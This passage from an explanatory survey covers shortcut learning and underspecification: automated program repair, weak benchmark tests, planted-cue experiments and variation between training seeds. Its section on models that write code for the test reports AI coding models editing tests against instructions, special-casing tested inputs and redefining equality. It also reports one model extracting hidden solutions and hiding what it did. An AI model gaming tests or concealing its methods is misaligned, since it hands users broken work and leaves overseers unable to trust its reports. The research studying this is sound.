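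They gave the instructor's tests to GenProg and to TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair), and graded the resulting patches on the held-out, generated tests. Each tool found a plausible patch for nearly 60% of the faulty programs it tried, but the median patch from each passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Giving the tools more of the instructor's tests produced better patches. But when a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break something than to fix something.

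The kind of test mattered too. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two sets and used the generated tests to guide the repair, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests. In one of their examples, a student's function for finding the median of three numbers returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. One of GenProg's patches added the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third".

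| Input | Median | Student's version | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (guided the repair) | 1 | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (held out) | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Only one of the six tests that guided this repair, with the input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its median happens to be the third number. The patch passed all six tests but failed two held-out tests that the student's version had passed.

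With a different random seed, GenProg instead added a final instruction to return the third number if no earlier condition applied. Smith and colleagues call this a reasonable solution but object to the student's checks for equal numbers, which remain in the code. Those checks are harmless, because when two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median. The second patch is correct for every input. GenProg can therefore return either a shortcut or the intended solution from the same tests, depending on the seed, so this repair procedure is underspecified.

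Smith and colleagues also graded the students' final programs on the held-out tests. Many of these failed some tests too, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant, although the students' results varied more. The students never saw the instructor's tests. They knew only how many their program passed, and their grade depended on that number. So a programmer can write a program that fits the tests better than the requirements without trying to exploit any particular test.

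### How a richer search can find fewer repairs

If GenProg's edits rarely include a correct patch, the obvious remedy is to allow more kinds of edit. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured the effect of this change using two of their own newer tools, SPR and Prophet. These tools can tighten or loosen a condition, make a statement run only in certain cases, or replace one variable with another.

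SPR and Prophet consider the same candidates but try them in a different order. SPR follows hand-written rules, starting with changes to existing conditions. Prophet learns its order from patches by human developers. It describes each candidate by a list of features f₁, f₂, … of the edit and the surrounding code, and gives it a probability proportional to

exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

The weights w₁, w₂, … are those that make the human patches most probable. Prophet then tests the most probable candidates first.

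Long and Rinard excluded 36 of the 105 bugs because they were really deliberate changes to what the software did. For each of the other 69, they built 16 search spaces. Each space allowed edits to the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without a richer set of conditions, and with or without a richer set of replacement expressions.

Correct patches were rare. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained one, and for the other 24, none contained more than four. In the parts of the search spaces that the tools explored within 12 hours, plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones.

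The exception was the interpreter for the programming language PHP, which had 8,471 tests, while the other seven programs had at most 773 each. For PHP's bugs, plausible patches were usually only tens of times as common as correct ones, and for three of the bugs every plausible patch was correct.

A tool that stops at its first plausible patch will miss a correct one further down its list, a problem Long and Rinard call blocking. The table combines their results for PHP and the other programs. The standard search covers 200 statements and uses neither extension, while the largest covers 2,000 and uses both.

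| Tool and search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch came first | Wrong patch came first | Nothing plausible in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, standard plus richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest search space contains correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet repairs nine fewer, partly because it runs out of time with about twelve times as many candidates to check. Adding only the richer conditions isolates the effect of blocking, because it makes no additional bugs repairable and causes no additional timeouts among the repairable ones. With this change, Prophet finds four times as many plausible patches, and the number of bugs for which a correct patch comes first falls from 15 to 11.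 Theorists have proved related results about program synthesis with expressive grammars.

Prophet's success with the standard search depends heavily on its ranking. Suppose a bug has one correct patch and 284 plausible wrong ones, which is roughly the average number of plausible patches outside PHP. In random order, the correct patch would come first once in 285 attempts. Long and Rinard considered a developer willing to read the first ten plausible patches for each bug. Outside PHP, this developer would find a correct patch for five bugs using Prophet's order, but for only about two using a random order. For PHP the figures were 11 and 10.4 because the tests had already removed most of the wrong patches, so a good inductive bias and a strong test suite can partly replace each other.

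These numbers may not apply to harder bugs. The correct patches in the study were all small and matched what the developers had written, so a ranking learned from human patches was especially likely to find them.

### Language models that write code

An LLM has much more information about the intended program than GenProg had, because it can read a description of what the developers want and has learned from a great deal of human code. Its programs are much more likely to be right, but weak tests still make them look better than they are.

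The first benchmarks for these models required short functions and checked them with a handful of tests. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, expanded the test suites of two such benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, by up to 80 times. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) credit it in *SWE-ABS* with showing that the original tests were inadequate.

Researchers then turned to SWE-bench, which uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and must write a patch. The benchmark grades the patch with tests that the developers added alongside their own fix, plus existing tests that should still pass. The model doesn't see the grading tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged fair.

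In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited the passing patches of three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They also gave an LLM each patch together with the developers' fix, and asked it to write a test that one would pass and the other fail. The tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect, which inflates the systems' scores by roughly six percentage points.

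One wrong patch closely resembles Kali's deletions. SymPy, a mathematics library, does not allow points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also rejected ordinary points when a setting called "evaluate" was off. The check relied on a function that gave a misleading result under that setting, and the developers corrected how the check used this result. The model's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. This fixed the user's example but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates under that setting.

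Yu and colleagues used LLMs to write tests for code that the existing tests never reached. They also had an LLM write subtly wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and then write tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

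Some of these rejections are debatable. In one task, developers changed how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. Their fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches omit this step and fail if the password is a number. Numeric passwords do not appear in the task's description, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid unfair tests by loosening any that rejected a patch that at least two of three LLMs classified as equivalent to the developers' fix. Even so, their figure depends more on machine judgement than the 11% does, and the two studies examined different systems.

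The number of errors found also depends on how thoroughly the auditors check. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add tests, identified 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified, partly by correcting the program that reads the test results. According to Yu and colleagues, UTBoost's new tests strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks, while their own strengthened about half.

On either estimate, most of the passing patches are correct. By contrast, only 5 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct, according to Long and Rinard. The bugs and tests differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but there is good reason to expect a large gap. GenProg tries patches until one passes, so it can accept a wrong patch that happens to pass the tests. On SWE-bench, the model writes a patch from the description, and the tests only grade it afterwards.

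Human reviewers are stricter than tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted. Many of the rejections were for poor style rather than wrong behaviour, so the result does not show that half of the passing patches are shortcuts.

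### Where the benchmarks stand now

Tests can also fail correct programs. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that were missing from the description, such as a particular name for a new function, and others checked for additional features that the description did not include.

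OpenAI also found that its own models, as well as Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce some of the developers' fixes or task descriptions from memory. In one task, the tests require a new option called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of Django. A model can therefore pass a hidden test because it has seen the answer, even if the description doesn't contain enough information to work it out.

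OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a further audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers found that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while an AI-assisted review found this in 4.1%. Making tasks harder doesn't make their tests more thorough. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to a sample of SWE-Bench Pro, they could strengthen the tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified.

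### Models that write code for the test

The wrong programs described so far came from a blind search or from models that couldn't see the tests. In ordinary work, a coding model can usually read the tests and may be able to edit them. It can then write code whose only purpose is to pass a particular test, which is called special-casing.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written request. For example, the request might be for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. No program can satisfy both, so every pass means that the model has violated the request. One version of the benchmark changes a single expected answer, and the other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

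The models had instructions to follow the request, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test's expected answer had been changed, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer.

The models edited the tests despite being told not to, added special cases for the tested inputs, made functions return different answers on successive calls, and redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. In the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, OpenAI's models mostly used special cases, while Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

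These rates depend strongly on the instructions. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. The stricter instruction to stop and explain lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

The models also cheated partly because they had no good alternative. They normally had to continue for a fixed number of turns, and received feedback after each failure. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

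More recent models still do this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a separate set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when instructed not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time it takes a person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6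 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR as saying that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

These evaluations used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so their rates can't be ranked. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview are not their makers' newest models, and the rates vary enough between models that the newest ones may behave differently.

### Misunderstanding the request or fitting the test

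We can't tell from a failed hidden test why a program is wrong. The model may have misread an ambiguous request, or it may have understood the request and written code to satisfy the tests instead. In the Django example, a programmer could reasonably have assumed that passwords are always text. Nothing suggests that the models that made this assumption were trying to exploit a weak test, which they couldn't see anyway.

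*ImpossibleBench* gives much better evidence of deliberate fitting, because the request is clear and the models have been told that it takes priority. A model that misunderstood "prime" might conceivably give a wrong answer for 7, but that misunderstanding would not lead it to redefine "equals" so that every comparison succeeds. Such code makes sense only as a response to the tests, whether or not a model can "know" what it is doing.

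A function that tests for primes correctly except for a special case at 7 is wrong on only one input. The SymPy patch, which may have been an honest mistake, did more damage because it disabled a safety check for every point created under that setting. But someone who hands work to a model has more reason to worry about the special case, because the same behaviour could produce a far worse program on another task.

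The two problems also need different remedies. For an ambiguous request, a developer can write a clearer description, or the model can ask a question. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but it doesn't help with ambiguity. It also made the models worse at the original tasks, where they had been using the tests legitimately to find their mistakes. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases. Generating extra tests and taking votes among several programs can help choose between readings of a request, but a model that can read the extra tests can write special cases for those too.

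## Controlled training experiments: planted cues and repeated runs

An auditor usually works with data someone else collected, so it is hard to tell why a classifier relies on one cue rather than another. Researchers can test this directly by building training data with several planted cues, each of known reliability and difficulty. They can also keep the data fixed and train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, to see which behaviours depend on the seed.

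### One simple cue against 49 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks 50 numerical cues at once, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. The one simple cue was positive for one label and negative for the other, so a single cut at zero separated the labels. Each of the other 49 had values in five bands with alternating labels, so separating the labels took four cuts. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of cuts (more exactly, the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary).

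To find out which cues a network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test examples so that they no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex cues at once did not change their answers. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a fully connected network still did not use the complex cues when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

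Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures when they placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

They then made the simple cue unreliable. In 10% of examples it took a value near zero, unrelated to the label, so a classifier using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The complex cues, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. After a search over learning rates and other training settings, the networks scored 94.0–94.9% on an i.i.d. test, and their accuracy fell to about 50% when the simple cue was shuffled. Training accuracy was 98–100%, so the networks had presumably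 memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

In the ties and conflicts discussed so far, the shortcut did at least as well as the intended solution on the i.i.d. test. Here the networks adopted a shortcut that did about five percentage points worse. An engineer who saw a score of 95% would have no reason to suspect that 100% was possible.

It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such experiments use partly artificial data because researchers lack a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Real data rarely contain a very simple cue that predicts the label almost perfectly, and networks trained on real data often combine cues. For instance, the language inference systems discussed earlier used both the premise and the crowd workers' habits.

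### What an untrained network makes easy

Counting cuts works for bands of numbers, but not for colours or shapes. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used a measure that also applies to pictures. They tested how easily a simple classifier can read a cue from the internal activity of an untrained network, which they call decoding. The network's random weights scramble a picture, but they preserve some of its properties much better than others.

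Hermann and Lampinen made 100,000 pictures by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In two untrained architectures, colour was the easiest property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They next trained networks on pictures in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks followed the same order, representing colour much more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. In some cases the neglected property became harder to decode than before training.

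This order is the reverse of the preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues reported in networks trained on ImageNet. Differences in measurement may explain some of the discrepancy, but texture is not always an easy cue. How easy a cue is depends on the pictures as well as the network.

A network may not use all the information that can be decoded from it, so Hermann and Lampinen ran another experiment that measured use directly. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other 16 contained a hard cue, a parity rule (XOR) that depends on how the digits combine. They kept the hard cue's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy cue's from 50% to 100%.

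When the easy cue was uninformative, the networks used the hard one. But by the time the easy cue was 80% accurate, they relied on it more than on the hard cue, which was 90% accurate. The exact switching point probably means little, since each network learned from only 256 examples and each condition had five runs. Still, the result agrees with that of Shah and colleagues, who used different data and a different measure of difficulty.

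### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separately varies a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

Each of their artificial examples has a label y, equal to +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s. Both numbers tend to be positive when y is +1 and negative when it is −1. The predictivity of a cue is the probability that its sign matches the label. For the core cue this is 0.9, and for the shortcut it is 0.9 or less. The network never sees the two numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

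x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the factors α_s and α_c determine how strongly each cue appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available.

The factors α_s and α_c do not change the information in the input. A classifier can cancel them by rescaling its weights, so the statistically best classifier gives the same answers at any ratio α_s/α_c. If a network's answers depend on the ratio, the cause must be its inductive bias.

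Even the best classifier gives the shortcut some weight, because it is also informative. With a predictivity of 0.85 for the shortcut and the correlation between cues that Hermann and colleagues chose, the best classifier weights the core value about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut value. They therefore measure a network's reliance on the shortcut and subtract the reliance of the best classifier. Suppose a classifier's answers match the sign of the shortcut value on a share a_s of evenly spaced test points, and the sign of the core value on a share a_c. Their measure is then equivalent to

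reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

which is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue.

When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, had almost no bias toward the more available cue, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced one. The bias also grew with depth in the test where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and appeared 64 times as strongly as the core cue. Under simplifying assumptions, Hermann and colleagues derive a matching difference between linear and nonlinear networks mathematically.

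In images, a cue's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network favoured the larger object's colour, even when it was the less reliable predictor. This may help explain why classifiers so often use the background, which usually covers more of a photograph than the object does.

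Hermann and colleagues tested that idea on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs land birds and water birds with backgrounds of land or water. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. They infer that the background must be more available than the bird. This is an argument by elimination, and "availability" could become a name for whatever predictivity fails to explain. But they also removed colour from the background, deleted patches of the background, and enlarged the bird, and each change improved accuracy on the mismatched pictures. These results are much better evidence because they had predicted the direction of the effect beforehand.

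A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label may be harder to separate in a trained network than in the design of a dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability from the network and finds that it rises with that correlation. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

### Many forecasts from the same early cases

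All of these experiments concern preferences that networks share. Hermann and Lampinen also noticed that networks trained on an easy property developed more similar internal representations than networks trained on a hard one. The similarity between two runs averaged 0.62 for shape and 0.41 for texture, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The seed may matter more where no cue is clearly the easiest.

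The epidemic model introduced earlier is a simple case of underspecification, because many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period fit the early case counts equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent from many starting values of the infectious period and got widely different forecasts from the same data. Forecasters narrow the range of forecasts with outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

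D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a model that is closer to a neural network. It computes

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

where W is a table of random weights that training never changes, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and θ is a list of weights fitted to the data. With more units than training examples, many choices of θ fit perfectly, and the procedure takes the smallest. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two networks with different random W have the same error on ordinary data. But for either network there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. The random draw of W therefore gives each network a weakness that an i.i.d. test cannot detect. The shift is tailored to hurt one particular network, though, so the result doesn't tell us how often a natural change would do the same.

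D'Amour and colleagues also tested a natural change in the data, using polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict traits such as eye pressure. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers sort them into clusters and keep one from each. The team built 1,000 scores that kept different variants. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, but their accuracy varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so a score's rank in one group was almost no guide to its rank in the other.

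### Fifty runs of an image classifier

Deep networks are too complicated for this kind of analysis, so D'Amour and colleagues trained them repeatedly instead. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with 50 different seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested every network on artificially damaged pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

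| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of scores across 50 ResNet-50 runs was 2.4 percentage points on pixelated pictures, more than 20 times the 0.11 on ordinary ones. With that spread, we would expect the best and worst runs to differ by roughly ten percentage points on pixelated pictures. A run's score on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its score on damaged ones, and a run that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another.

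However, the average drop is much larger than the spread. Every ResNet-50 run did badly on pixelated pictures, so most of the failure comes from something the runs have in common, and the seed accounts for only a small part.

### The same procedure in a clinic

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with medical systems. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The networks performed similarly on images from the four types of camera used in training, but varied more on images from a fifth type. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease) on the familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that bought new equipment could therefore get reliable probabilities from one network and misleading ones from the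 other, even though the two had looked the same in the original test.

Another system predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test, which most patients have in the morning as part of a routine set. Patients who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it can therefore indicate that staff are worried, as can ink marks around suspicious skin lesions.

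D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of this system, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more across the 15 versions. In two networks that differed only in their seed, the changes to the data reversed many more decisions in one than in the other, and the reversals mostly occurred at different points in the patients' records.

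A preliminary version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. Time of day therefore seems to have been an optional cue, whereas the hospital cue in the pneumonia study improved the i.i.d. score.

### A hundred BERTs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained copy of BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI examples. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of those examples.

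Their scores differed greatly on HANS, the set of sentence pairs on which word-overlap rules fail. The table covers the pairs where each rule gives the wrong answer.

| Type of pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
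| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Some models almost always accepted that "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor", while others rejected most inferences of this kind. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the better and worse models lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning that a straight line from the weights of one kind of model to those of the other passes through weights with a higher loss.

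BERT's lexical overlap scores in the original HANS study and in *UNMASK* both lie well within the range that McCoy and colleagues got from repeated runs of one procedure, so variation between runs is enough to explain the difference between the two scores.

But some failures appeared with every seed. No model scored above 4% on passive sentences or 14% on subsequence pairs. The strength of the lexical overlap rule depended partly on the seed, but training reliably produced the other shortcuts, so a researcher who looked only for disagreement between runs would have missed them.

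D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to BERT-large, which has 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. HANS scores again varied far more than MultiNLI scores, and they depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Many developers build products on one publicly released copy of a model, so those products all inherit whatever the model learned in that one pretraining run.

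They used the same five copies to study gender. In one task, the models scored how similar two sentences are. For each profession on a list, such as doctor, the researchers took the difference between two scores: the similarity of "a woman is walking" to "a doctor is walking", and the similarity of "a man is walking" to "a doctor is walking". They then measured how strongly this difference correlated with the actual percentage of women in each profession. Across 100 fine-tuned models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models did about equally well on the ordinary task. In a task about identifying whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

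Models with stronger gender associations were not noticeably more accurate, so the associations were unnecessary for the task. But even the weakest associations were well above zero, so choosing the seed that produced them would have reduced the problem without removing it.

### How much of the spread is sampling noise?

Two equally good networks will usually get different scores on a finite test, because each happens to get different questions wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between runs comes from this. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The best and worst scores differed by 1.4 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average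 on the other, so almost all of their advantage was luck.

Jordan also derives a way to estimate the real variation. Suppose the test has n questions, and let vᵢ be the variance across runs of the error on question i, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. Then

real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n²]

The subtracted term is the variance we would see if the runs' mistakes on different questions were independent. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent mistakes would give 0.145. The estimated real standard deviation was only 0.033.

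Runs differ more when the test data differ from the training data. Across 1,000 runs of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Jordan estimates a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary pictures and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. This supports the main claim of D'Amour and colleagues, that runs can be almost equally good on familiar data and still differ on unfamiliar data. Jordan used a cleaner method and many more runs than they did.

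D'Amour and colleagues checked in several ways whether the differences between runs were noise, with mixed results. For ObjectNet, they estimated how much the scores would vary if mistakes were spread at random among the runs. The actual variation was larger for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001). On ordinary ImageNet, it was about what chance would produce. The extra variation on the new retinal camera also seems real (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from that camera.

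The evidence on skin types is weaker. The accuracy of ten networks that classify skin conditions varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set, but some groups were small. D'Amour and colleagues therefore shuffled the skin-type labels to calculate how often groups of the same size would vary as much by chance.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
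| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out. Even if there were no real effect, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they shouldn't carry much weight.

Sampling noise cannot explain the spread in the 100 models' HANS scores. HANS has about 1,000 pairs for each sentence type, so at an accuracy of 19%, sampling noise would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The models' scores on pairs with swapped subjects and objects had a standard deviation of 17 points.

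### Rashomon sets and individual decisions

Repeated runs are a way of sampling from what statisticians call a Rashomon set. For a given family of models and a small tolerance ε, this is the set of all models f such that

loss(f) ≤ lowest achievable loss + ε

Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set give different answers for the same case. D'Amour and colleagues connect their work to both ideas.

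The size of the set depends on the tolerance ε. If ε is too large, the set includes models that are simply worse, which would be expected to do worse on stress tests too. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether i.i.d. scores predicted stress-test scores within each group of runs. The relationship was weak in most cases but moderate for BiT on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47, so some of the variation in BiT's ObjectNet scores may reflect ordinary differences in quality.

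Changing only the seed explores a small part of the set of models that score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing the optimiser, batch size or learning rate would reveal many more. Their measured spreads therefore probably underestimate how much a pipeline leaves undetermined, at least where noise is not a problem.

Differences between training runs also matter when average accuracy stays the same. Two ResNet-50 runs with almost the same accuracy gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. If a hospital used networks that disagreed like this, a patient's diagnosis could depend on which one it had installed.

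### Do larger models agree more?

BiT is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on far more data. Pairs of BiT runs disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet pictures, about half the rate for ResNet-50. But the spread in overall scores was not consistently smaller for BiT. On pixelated pictures, it was 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for BiT, while on pictures with altered contrast it was 0.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.9 for BiT. The BiT runs all used the same pretrained network, so these results do not measure variation due to pretraining.

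Jordan fine-tuned two language models 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the larger model's results varied more between runs. The estimated real standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Size may not be the direct cause, because fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable. Jordan cites earlier work suggesting that training for longer at a lower learning rate can help.

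More recent studies also find large differences between seeds, but most don't isolate a shortcut. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on two collections of language tasks. On three of the tasks, the variances across seeds correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points. No seed was best overall. These are ordinary benchmark scores, and some test sets are small, so part of the variation is probably the kind of noise that Jordan describes.

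*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) separates sampling error from variation between fine-tuning seeds more clearly. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions and a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between seeds was roughly twice as large. Before running the same training recipe twice, the researchers had been comparing recipes by differences smaller than the variation between seeds.

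*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds to estimate how much training randomness affects language models' human-like cognitive biases, which standard benchmarks don't measure. It notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Repeating the pretraining of a leading model would cost vastly more. Nobody seems to have published anything like the 100-BERT experiment for a current model of that size, so we don't know whether scale narrows the spread between runs. The older results suggest that larger models fail less often on average, but give little reason to assume that two runs will fail in the same places.

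### Networks that write programs

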